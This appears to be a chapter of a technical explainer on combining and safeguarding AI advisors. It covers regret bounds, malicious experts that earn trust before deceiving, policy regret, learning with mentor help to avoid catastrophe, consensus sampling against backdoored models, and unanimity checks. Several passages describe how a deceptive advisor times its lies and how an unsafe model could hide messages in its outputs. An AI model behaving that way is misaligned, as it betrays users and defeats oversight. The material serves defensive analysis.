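Hedge and EXP3 are designed to match the best single advisor, but a vote among several advisors can be more accurate than any one of them. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) present two ways to learn the best voting committee. One starts with every model and removes weak ones. When the record shows with high confidence that one model is less accurate than another, the method calculates whether the majority vote would do better without the weaker model and any others that appear even less accurate.

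The other method keeps every model but gives the more accurate ones more votes. For questions with two possible answers and independent errors, the best number of votes for a model with accuracy *p* is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 votes and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. With more than two answers, no formula this simple exists, and the method has to search for the best number of votes for each model.

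Liu and Etesami proved no-regret guarantees for both methods and tested them on language models in runs of up to 10,000 rounds. They compared the elimination method with combinatorial UCB and the weighted vote with the zooming algorithm. Both baselines are general bandit methods.

| Task | Models | Method | Accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Regret | Baseline's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
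| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9 | Weighted vote | 92.7% | 60.4% | 587 | 3,443 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | Elimination | 81.0% | 66.4% | 677 | 1,065 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 5 | Weighted vote | 73.5% | 69.4% | 361 | 740 |

The new methods found good committees much faster than the baselines did. These comparisons do not show how much better the committees did than the best single model, which is the alternative most users would consider.

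Both methods calculate a committee's accuracy from its members' individual accuracies, as if their errors were independent. Liu and Etesami argue that the methods' guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, because the methods use only those individual accuracies. But the methods can then choose the wrong committee, because they overestimate the accuracy of a vote among models that share errors. They also always rank a slightly more accurate model above a weaker one that makes different mistakes.

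Hedge can avoid the independence assumption by treating each possible committee as an advisor and recording how its votes turn out. Five models can form 31 committees, and the regret bound against the best of them is 41 over 1,000 questions. With twenty models, there are about a million possible committees, but the bound rises only to 83. This method requires every model to answer every question.

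## Dishonest advisors and losses that cannot be undone

Hedge's regret bound holds for any outcomes, even if somebody chooses the losses to do as much damage as possible. An *adversarial advisor* chooses its advice to harm the decision maker or to serve a conflicting aim. The proof does not assume honest advice, so the bound holds even if such an advisor knows the method, the weights and the next outcome, as long as it does not know which advisor the method will randomly pick next.

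But the bound only compares the decision maker with the best advisor in the pool. If every advisor is dishonest, the decision maker would do about as badly as the least harmful one. The flood office avoids this because its pool includes the fallback of never closing, which is a fixed rule, so it can't be dishonest. The bound also requires a known maximum loss and enough decisions for a total regret of about 26 to be small by comparison. An advisor that behaves well until the stakes are high can exploit both requirements.

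### An advisor that earns trust first

Suppose a help desk uses Hedge to choose between two AI models, with η = 0.105 and a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. Model A is right on 40 questions that model B gets wrong, and the two do equally well on the rest. The ratio of A's weight to B's is then exp(0.105 × 40), or about 67 to 1, so A holds 98.5% of the weight. If A then starts to give wrong answers where B is right, it takes about 40 of these errors before their weights are equal.

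| Questions on which the models differ | A's errors | B's errors | Desk's expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 while A builds its lead | 0 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 40 while A loses it | 40 | 0 | 33.8 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40.5 |

The desk makes only half an error more than it would have made with either model alone. If A kept being wrong, the desk would make about 7 more errors, however long this lasted. The total stays bounded because A loses weight as fast as it gained it, so it has to prevent about 33 errors before it can cause 34.

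This works only if every question has the same stakes. Suppose the desk could lose 500 on one question, and A gives its first wrong answer on that one. The desk's expected loss is 0.985 × 500, or about 493. Hedge's bound does not help. It requires losses between 0 and 1, and rescaling losses of up to 500 to fit that range raises the best bound for two models and 1,000 questions from 18.6 to about 9,300 in the original units. The desk would lose only 1,499 if it got every question wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing.

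If the desk knew that exactly one question would carry a loss this large, it could choose η to bring the bound down to about 295. But η would then be about 0.005, and a lead of 40 errors would give A only 55% of the weight, so the desk would learn almost nothing from its record in exchange for protection on one question.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses the same problem for someone who must decide whether to trust a person of uncertain motives. Only actions can show reliability, so an advisor benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations benefits from later using that reputation to deceive. In the help-desk example, one wrong answer does more harm than A's earlier good answers prevented if it is more than about 34 times as harmful as an ordinary error. The same figures apply to a model with no hostile aim that is reliable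 on routine questions but happens to fail on a rare one where an error does great harm.

### Advisors that time their lies

When all stakes are equal, a malicious advisor can still gain something by watching its own weight. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a system with two advisors who answer yes-or-no questions. The honest one is right with probability μ each time. The malicious one knows the correct answer and wants the system to lose as much as possible. The system takes the weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the distance between that average and the correct answer. After each error, the system multiplies the mistaken advisor's weight by a fixed number ε, which makes this Hedge with η = −ln ε.

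If the malicious advisor has to fix its whole plan in advance, lying every time does almost as much damage as the best plan. Etesami and colleagues conclude from this that the method is not robust, but the damage is small under either plan. With ε = 0.9 and equal starting weights, an advisor that always lies adds about 7 errors in total, however many questions the user asks. The long-run loss per question is 1 − μ, the same as for the honest advisor alone. A user could benefit from the liar by adding an advisor to the pool that always recommends the opposite, since that advisor would never be wrong.

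An advisor that adapts can do lasting damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, prove this with a simple strategy in which the malicious advisor lies when its weight is at the starting level and tells the truth when it is one step lower. Suppose the honest advisor is right 80% of the time and each error halves an advisor's weight.

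| Malicious advisor's weight | Its answer | Honest advisor right (80%) | Honest advisor wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | False | Loss 0.5, weight falls to 33% | Loss 1, weight unchanged |
| 33% | True | No loss, weight unchanged | Loss 0.67, weight returns to 50% |

In the long run, the malicious advisor has half the weight on 20% of questions and a third on the other 80%. The system's average loss is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.133 = 0.227, compared with 0.2 for the honest advisor alone. The malicious advisor does all its damage by lying when its weight is high. It lies on 20% of questions, so its error rate is also 20%, and nobody has a reason to suspect it based on its accuracy.

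Bayraktar and colleagues write that the method "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". This is consistent with the regret bound, because the bound for a fixed learning rate is ln *N*/η + η*T*/8, and the second term grows with every question. Halving a weight corresponds to η = 0.69, which allows an extra loss of up to 0.087 per question, and the strategy above adds 0.027. The regret bound limits the long-run loss to 0.287, which is tighter than the paper's own upper bound of 1 − μ², or 0.36.

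The remedy is to lower the learning rate as the record grows. With η = √(8 ln 2 / *t*) on question *t*, Bayraktar and colleagues prove directly from the regret bound that the average loss returns to 1 − μ whatever the malicious advisor does. The system loses at most about 38 more than the honest advisor would over 1,000 questions, and at most about 118 more over 10,000. No method can guarantee a long-run loss below 1 − μ, because the malicious advisor could guess at random and leave only the honest advice to learn from.

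A help desk may prefer a fixed rate because it adjusts faster when a supplier updates a model. A fixed rate leaves the desk somewhat exposed to this kind of timing, but the strategy above would add only about 0.004 per question at η = 0.105.

### What the advisors would have done otherwise

Regret compares the user's loss with the loss another choice would have caused on each occasion, given the same history. It ignores how the advisors would have behaved if the user had acted differently from the start. This doesn't matter for the river, which rises or falls regardless of what the office does, or for a model with fixed weights that answers each question without any memory of earlier ones. But a supplier can react to a customer's past choices, and so can a model if it retains information about its user or its developer retrains it on user feedback.

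*Policy regret* takes these reactions into account. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define it as the user's total loss minus what the user would have lost by following one option from the start, with the other side reacting to that option. In their extreme example, the opponent looks only at the user's first choice. If that choice is option A, the user loses 1 in every later round whatever they do. Otherwise, the user loses nothing in later rounds. A user who starts with A loses 999 over 1,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero, because no other choice would have helped in any of those rounds, but the policy regret is 999.

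Such an opponent exists for any method the user might adopt, so no method can guarantee low policy regret against all opponents. A method can even achieve low ordinary regret without doing well, by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad.

A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the user's last *m* choices. The user keeps each choice for a batch of more than *m* decisions and updates the weights once per batch. Only the first *m* decisions in a batch can reflect earlier choices, so the rest show how the opponent treats someone who stays with that option.

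The drawback is slow learning. Suppose two suppliers react to a help desk's last five choices, and the desk sees only the results of the model it uses. With EXP3 and batches of 71 questions, the bound on policy regret over 10,000 questions is about 0.22 per question, compared with 0.017 for ordinary regret. Over a million questions, with longer batches, the policy regret bound is still about 0.05 per question.

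Keeping ordinary regret low can also be the wrong aim. Suppose an AI supplier does careful work, worth 4 units a week, if the desk paid its bill in full the week before, and careless work, worth 1, if it didn't. Paying in full costs 1, so a desk that always pays gets 3 a week and one that never pays gets 1. But in any single week the quality of the work is already settled, so not paying saves 1. Always paying therefore has an ordinary regret of 1 a week. The desk can make that regret small only by almost never paying, which leaves it 2 a week worse off.

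Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the two aims can conflict, so that achieving either rules out the other. They also show that the conflict disappears if both sides pursue their own interests with no-regret methods whose choices change little when the last few moves change. Both sides then have low policy regret as well. Hedge and EXP3 are stable in this sense, but the supplier in the example is not, because a single unpaid bill changes its work completely.

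### Catastrophe and asking for help

All these guarantees concern the sum of losses, so good decisions can make up for bad ones. But a surgical robot that kills a patient cannot make up for it by operating well afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies payoffs instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of getting through one decision without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product is the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe.

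Small risks accumulate quickly under this objective. A learner that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 5%, its risk per decision can be no more than about 1 in 19,500. A method's total regret, not just its average regret, therefore has to shrink to zero.

A learner cannot safely find out which actions are catastrophic by trying them. In this model, it can instead ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It can reuse the mentor's action in a similar situation, which adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a constant.

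Even so, the learner must in general keep asking or face almost certain catastrophe. The proof uses a world with no pattern to learn. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and *L* is 1. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies at random between sections, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

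A learner that faces a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those, so it makes about 450,000 risky choices, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe throughout.

Asking once in every section would solve this example, but the theorem concerns the worst case, where the number of sections grows too. If questions become a vanishing share of all decisions, some world of this kind brings the chance of catastrophe arbitrarily close to 1. The number of sections must grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because otherwise each section would be so narrow that a wrong guess would do almost no harm.

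### When a few questions are enough

The learner can ask less and less often if it knows what kind of rule the mentor follows and that kind is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which rules of that kind can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "close the barrier when the river is above a certain level" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them closes the barrier at a low level and leaves it open at a higher one. Each answer therefore narrows down where the threshold can be. In the patternless world, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

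A finite VC dimension is enough for the guarantee if nobody can choose the exact situations the learner meets. An opponent who could choose them could keep presenting river levels in the range where the learner is still unsure of the threshold. Against such an opponent, the guarantee requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that threshold rules on a continuous scale do not meet.

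The method that Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose combines Hedge with requests for help:

1. Run Hedge over a finite set of rules that closely approximates all the rules the mentor might follow.
2. Occasionally ask the mentor at random, and update the weights only then.
3. Before acting on Hedge's choice, look for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If there is none, ask.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low. The third step keeps each mistake small, because the learner acts alone only in situations close to ones where the mentor took the same action. With both in place, the total added risk and the share of decisions that require asking the mentor approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

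A robot can easily avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to learners that must also earn a high reward, in settings where an action can permanently change what comes next. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. A learner without help cannot tell which is which.

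Some earlier definitions of regret would count a learner in Hell as successful, because they compare it with a mentor in the same Hell, where every action is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the learner's history with a separate history for the mentor from the same starting point, which is the same correction that policy regret makes. Under conditions like those above, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks a question approaches zero.

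The number of questions is still very large. If *n* features describe a situation, it grows in proportion to *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions would need this many questions:

| Features | Share of decisions that need a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |

The limit on the added risk of catastrophe shrinks just as slowly, so with five features a million decisions are too few for a useful guarantee. The method also assumes that the learner can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is still an unsolved problem. The paper therefore describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm is valuable because it shows that a learner can, in principle, learn safely while needing less help over time.

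### The mentor is a fallback too

All these results measure the learner against the mentor, so their value depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

A user who follows this advice needs a reason outside the method to trust the mentor. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a mentor's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 19,500 per decision, the user would need about 58,000 decisions without a catastrophe, all under conditions like those the mentor will face later. If the mentor is another AI model, it could also build up that record and then fail on the decision that matters, as model A did.

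Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a learner that has nobody to ask and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. If it does nothing, its reward is always 0 and it doesn't find out what the policy would have earned. If it follows the policy, its reward is at most 1, but its loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance from them.

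Many standard bandit methods start by trying every option once, and here that trial can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the first situation is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite, and the loss can grow in proportion to the distance. Liaw and Plaut avoid this by letting the learner act only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where past results have not shown that acting does harm. If new situations keep coming from the same source, the average regret shrinks to zero. If every situation is far from familiar, no method can learn safely, and the only prudent course is to always do nothing.

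This works only if doing nothing is safe. A factory robot can usually stop, but the flood office's barrier is open when nobody acts, so the office's safe action is to close it, at a loss of 1 each time.

### Limiting what one failure can cost

Capping the stakes restores the assumption that Hedge requires. If the help desk sends every question with a possible loss above 5 to its fallback, the regret bound for two models over 1,000 such questions is 93 instead of 9,300. The cap has to apply to the combined stakes of all decisions the model makes before results come in, not just to each decision. If a trusted model answers 500 ordinary questions before the first complaint arrives, the weights cannot change until after those answers are given. Getting all of them wrong would cause the same loss of 493 as one wrong answer on a question worth 500.

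*Staged reliance* raises the cap as the advisor's record grows. A record of small decisions is weak evidence of how an adversarial advisor will behave on large ones, so the size of each stage matters more than the length of the record. One safe rule is never to risk more than the advisor has already saved compared with the fallback, so that a betrayal can at most cancel those savings. Model A had saved the desk about 33 errors relative to model B, so the rule would have limited the risk to about 33 errors. The rule does not work for deaths or other losses that earlier savings cannot offset.

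Fixed Share, the variant of Hedge that keeps redistributing a little weight, limits how much trust an advisor can accumulate. With two advisors, η = 0.105 and a redistributed share of 0.001, about 50 errors by the leading advisor are enough to equalize their weights, however long it has been ahead.

Holding each choice for longer helps against suppliers who react to recent choices, but a desk committed to one model for 71 questions cannot respond to a betrayal until the batch ends. Expanding an advisor's role slowly avoids this drawback as long as the user can reduce the role at once. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, warns that organisations under productivity pressure keep delegating more without scaling back. It recommends keeping a written record of every delegated task, with its level of autonomy and past results, and treating it as routine to move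 a task back to a person.

Limits can also depend on whether someone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter controls for sending an email, executing a trade or deleting a database than for drafting the email or flagging a database entry. Splitting a task this way lets a person do the irreversible step themselves. The paper also calls for "steeper authority gradients" on irreversible tasks, meaning a larger gap in authority between whoever delegates and whoever does the work. That is hard to reconcile with evidence it cites from aviation and medicine, where such gaps discouraged junior staff from speaking up and led to errors. A model that tends to agree with its user may be just as unlikely to object to a bad instruction.

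The flood office can easily recover from a needless closure, but an unprotected flood may do permanent damage. The office can therefore close the barrier whenever either the AI or the river gauge signals danger. If the AI is as good as described, the office loses about 1 unit a year more than it would by following the gauge alone. If the AI is dishonest, it still cannot cause a flood that the gauge would have prevented. The worst it can do is raise an alarm every week, which brings the loss to 1 unit a week and is easy to notice.

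## Acting only where several models agree

An office that closes its barrier whenever the AI or the gauge signals danger leaves it open only when both indicate safety. A similar rule works for advisors that write code or medical advice, where the decision maker refuses any answer that too few models support. This refusal, called an *abstention*, returns the decision to the fallback.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) describes a method of this kind, which Kalai developed at OpenAI with the cryptographers Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir. The method does not rely on an advisor's track record, so an advisor cannot earn trust first and abuse it later. It targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting the answer, such as a hidden security flaw in a program or a secret message encoded in a picture.

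### How consensus sampling works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a program can calculate how likely one model was to write what another model wrote. Kalai points out that people cannot do this, since someone who draws a cat cannot say how likely they were to produce that particular drawing.

The user has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also chooses *R*, the maximum number of attempts.

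1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
4. After a rejection, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, the user assumes that two are safe, and *R* is 5. A question has only two possible answers, one of them unsafe.

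| | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the three models | 0.001, 0.001, 0.9 | 0.999, 0.999, 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt produces it | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| Average of the two smallest probabilities | 0.001 | 0.5495 |
| Chance of acceptance once produced | 0.3% | 78.6% |
| Chance that an attempt produces it and the method accepts it | 0.1% | 55.0% |

Following a random model would give the unsafe answer 30% of the time. Consensus sampling guarantees a rate of at most 0.5%, and the actual rate here is 0.18%. Each attempt fails with probability 0.4495, so all five attempts fail and the method abstains in 0.4495⁵, or about 1.8%, of cases.

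### Why the guarantee holds

The risk of an unsafe answer is guaranteed to be at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

1. An attempt produces a given answer with a probability equal to the average over all *k* models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities.
2. The *s* smallest probabilities have an average no higher than the average over any particular *s* models, including the *s* safest.
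3. Adding this up over all unsafe answers shows that one attempt returns an unsafe answer with at most the average risk of the *s* safest models. With *R* attempts, the risk is at most *R* times as large.

Nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand, because the argument works for any set of answers.

The unsafe models' influence is also limited. The method behaves as if the safe models had written *R* answers and an adversary could only choose one of them or force an abstention. With five attempts, the adversary has six possible outcomes to choose from, so an unsafe model can hide at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information in a response. Over a thousand responses, this could add up to about 2,600 bits, enough for a message of some 320 characters.

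Multiplying the risk by *R* leaves a useful guarantee only if safe models almost never produce the harmful output. Kalai says today's models may have a 5% chance of falling for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around their safety training. With *R* = 10, the guarantee would be a useless 50%. If a safe model produces a hidden security flaw in one program in a million, the same *R* guarantees a rate of at most one in 100,000. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once, which leaves too few safe ones. The method is better suited to protecting against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in one model.

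### Assuming too many safe models

The choice of *s* matters more than the choice of *R*. If two of the three models in the example gave the unsafe answer a probability of 0.9, a user who still assumed that two models were safe would get that answer 80% of the time. This is worse than the 60% risk from following a model chosen at random, because the method favours answers that the two bad models agree on.

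Setting *s* = 1, which assumes only one safe model, would hold the risk to 0.4% in either situation, but the method would abstain on 59% of questions. A single model could also block every answer by giving each one a probability near zero. When a majority of the models are safe and *s* is set accordingly, the others cannot do this. In the original example, the third model could raise abstentions from 1.8% to at most 3.1%.

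When only one model favors an answer, the method cannot tell whether that answer is good or bad. Suppose the table describes a hard diagnosis that only the third model gets right, so the correct answer is the one with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9. The method then returns the wrong diagnosis about 98% of the time. A group that uses it loses most of the benefit of having one model that is more accurate than the others.

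The reported probabilities must also match how each model actually produces its answers. Suppose the third model always outputs the unsafe answer, but its reported probabilities are the same as those of the two safe models. The method then accepts the first answer every time, and a third of the answers are unsafe. The user therefore has to calculate the probabilities from the models themselves, which is usually impossible with a commercial model that returns only text.

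### Answers that do not overlap

Two models can give the same advice without ever writing the same answer. For example, one might always begin with "Please see a doctor" and the other with "You should see a doctor". The *overlap* between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each answer. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never write the same answer, like these two, have an overlap of 0.

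With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, where R is the number of attempts. The limit is 59% for 5 attempts and 4% for 30, but the risk guarantee is six times as weak with 30 attempts as with 5. No other method can abstain less often without a weaker worst-case guarantee. For long texts the overlap can be tiny. With two models whose overlap is one in a million, the user would need about three million attempts to get an answer 95% of the time, and the guarantee would be worthless.

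Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested the method on language models. They trained four copies of a small model on the same language task and on medical advice, which was harmful for some copies and sound for the others. With *s* = 1 and up to 20 attempts, consensus sampling answered only one or two of 80 medical requests, whatever the mix of harmful and sound copies. With one harmful copy and *s* = 3, which correctly assumed three safe copies, it answered 78, and one of those answers was bad. The sound copies had trained on identical data, so their answers probably overlapped much more than those of models from different companies would.

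Narang and colleagues look for agreement on each *token* (a word or part of a word) instead of on the whole answer. One of their rules takes the lowest probability any copy gives to each possible next token and rescales the results to add up to 1. Another keeps a change from the original, untrained model's probability for a token only if every copy changed it in the same direction, and otherwise uses the original probability.

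The second rule answered every request. Between 3 and 4 of its 80 medical answers were bad, even when three of the four copies had learned harmful advice. Its accuracy on the language task was about 87%, compared with 66% for the original model. On a separate panel with five harmful copies and one sound one, the second rule gave 5 bad answers to 320 requests, and the lowest-probability rule gave 22. Consensus sampling gave 2, but it answered only 89 requests.

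But rescaling removes the guarantee. Suppose one model gives continuation A a 99% probability, another gives B 99%, and both give C the remaining 1%. The lowest-probability rule then chooses C every time. Consensus sampling with *s* = 1 and five attempts would abstain in 95% of such cases.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor called Reliable Consensus Sampling. The paper argues that the original method abstains too often and that unsafe models can collude to make it reject safe answers by giving those answers very low probabilities.

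The successor records the rejected answers. After *R* failures, it shortlists up to *s* of those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

In the two-answer example, this eliminates the 1.8% of abstentions and raises the risk from 0.18% to 0.42%, which seems a fair exchange. But if the third model always gives the unsafe answer, consensus sampling's risk is 0.19%, while the successor's rises to at least 1.6%, more than three times the original guarantee. When the first five attempts fail, the successor can choose the unsafe answer because one model always gives it.

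For these cases, the paper's risk bound adds a term equal to the chance that all *R* attempts fail times the chance that the answer then chosen is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large *R*. In its own simulations, though, consensus sampling abstained in most cases, so the successor would have had to use its last step just as often.

| Source of the final answer | Consensus sampling | Successor |
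|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe: safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |
| Colluding unsafe models: safe model | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Unsafe model | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No answer | 83.0% | 0% |

The paper reports a large improvement in safety because it measures safety as the share of all cases in which a safe model wrote the answer, so an abstention counts as a failure. The same figures show that the successor returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models. The original guarantee concerns what an answer contains, which neither number measures. An unsafe model may well write a harmless answer that the safe models also support.

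For models whose probabilities are unavailable, the paper suggests asking each model to score the candidate answers. That would make the method much more widely usable, but a dishonest model can report any score.

### Accepting only unanimous answers

For questions with short answers, a user can ask several models and act only if they all agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The shares for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are calculated from how often all four models gave the same wrong answer.

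| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85% | 99.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | about 48% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | about 13% | 76.9% |

On MATH-500, accepting only answers with three votes out of four covered 94% of the questions, and 98.5% of the accepted answers were correct. The GPQA result may not be typical. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the set-up probably lowered the models' scores.

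In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a panel of models immediately agreed on 59% of a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The same paper tests whether showing the models counter-evidence exposes false agreement. Wrong unanimous answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases, and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. If these rates held for the exam questions, rejecting every answer that changed would lower the error rate from 13.4% to about 10.5% at best, and the check would still miss most of the shared mistakes.

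A user with one main model can also abstain when a second model disagrees with its answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) finds that, across 15 pairs of models, abstaining based on this kind of signal gave higher accuracy than abstaining based on the first model's own uncertainty, when both methods answered the same number of questions.

### What an abstention costs

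Kalai says that abstaining is "not the worst failure mode", while *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* considers it unacceptable for ordinary work such as diagnosis or programming. Either view can be right, depending on what people can do when the models abstain. A company that rejects a suspicious program can have an engineer write one instead, but a patient with an urgent question at night may have nobody else to ask.

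A safety guarantee that counts abstentions as safe leaves out the risk from what the user does next. In the two-answer example, suppose the user responds to an abstention by following a random model. This fallback is used in only 1.8% of cases, but it adds 0.55 percentage points of risk to the method's own 0.18. Three-quarters of the total risk then comes from the fallback. Asking the same models again doesn't solve this either, because it amounts to raising *R*, which weakens the guarantee.

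Stricter rules send more right answers to the fallback. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a rule that acts only when it can exclude every answer but one at a chosen error rate. On questions where models agreed unanimously after debating, the rule stopped 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. A simple cutoff on the leading answer's score did about as well, stopping 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

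Suppose 10 of every 100 unanimous answers are wrong. The first rule sends about 37 of them to the fallback, 8 wrong and 29 right, and the error rate among the rest falls to 2.9%. If the fallback is a person who always finds the right answer, the rule is worthwhile when a wrong answer costs more than about 4.5 times as much as a check. That threshold is higher if the fallback makes mistakes, and if it is wrong on more than about 22% of those 37 questions, it would produce more errors than the rule prevents.

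The flood office can calculate the exact loss from abstaining. Suppose it follows its AI and river gauge when they agree, with a loss of 0.092 a week, and uses a fallback in the 26% of weeks when they disagree.

| Fallback when the signals disagree | Cost from those weeks | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the barrier open | 0.240 | 0.332 |
| Close the barrier | 0.263 | 0.356 |
| Ask an engineer who is always right | 0.024, plus fees | 0.116, plus fees |

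The first two fallbacks lead to nearly the same loss because floods come in 9.1% of the weeks when the signals disagree, close to the 10% at which closing becomes worthwhile. Calling the engineer can reduce the average loss by up to 0.82 units per call, almost as much as the loss from a needless closure. An engineer who was no better than a coin toss in those weeks would not reduce it at all.

When models disagree, more models can be consulted before a person has to step in. Liu asked two models first and consulted two more only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the four-model panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per question instead of 4. But if the first two models make the same mistake, the other two aren't consulted and can't correct it.

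## Competition among advisors with their own aims

Most of the methods so far protect a user from bad advice without changing what the advisors offer. A company that sells an AI advisor decides how the model behaves, and it may want users to buy its products or share its politics. But its rivals can offer the same users something better. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can give a user advice about as good as she would get from a company that fully shared her aims, even if no such company exists. The result depends on how the companies' aims differ.

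### Biases that cancel

A *utility function* gives one party's payoff for every combination of the user's action and the true state of the world. In the paper's main example, a doctor consults medical AI models whose utility functions reward good treatment for patients but also favour one manufacturer's drugs.

Suppose each of two drugs is better for half of the patients, and each drug's maker supplies a model that can identify the better drug for each patient. The doctor's payoff is 0.5 for prescribing the better drug and 0.3 for the worse one. Each maker gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 0.2 if she prescribes its drug or minus 0.2 if she prescribes its rival's.

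| Better drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each maker wants every patient to get its own drug, even patients the other drug would suit better. But one maker's gain from a sale is the other's loss, so the average of their payoffs equals the doctor's payoff in every row.

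The general requirement is the *convex-hull condition*. (The convex hull of several utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages.) If the companies have utility functions *U₁* to *Uₖ* and the user has *u*, there must be weights *wᵢ* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action *a* and state *y*

|*w₁U₁*(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₖUₖ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

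Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

### Why a company would choose honesty

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each company, in which no company can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose neither maker's model gives any information about which drug is better, and the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. Her average payoff is 0.4, maker A's is 0.6 and maker B's is 0.2. If maker B switches to a model that always names the better drug, the doctor follows it and all three average 0.5. Maker B gains 0.3 by switching, so the original policies were not a Nash equilibrium.

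The same reasoning applies whenever the doctor averages less than 0.5. Because the makers' payoffs always add up to twice hers, full honesty would raise their total, so at least one maker would gain by switching to it. If the weighted mix matches the user's aims only to within ε, her equilibrium payoff can fall short by up to 2ε, because the mix may be off by ε both before and after the switch.

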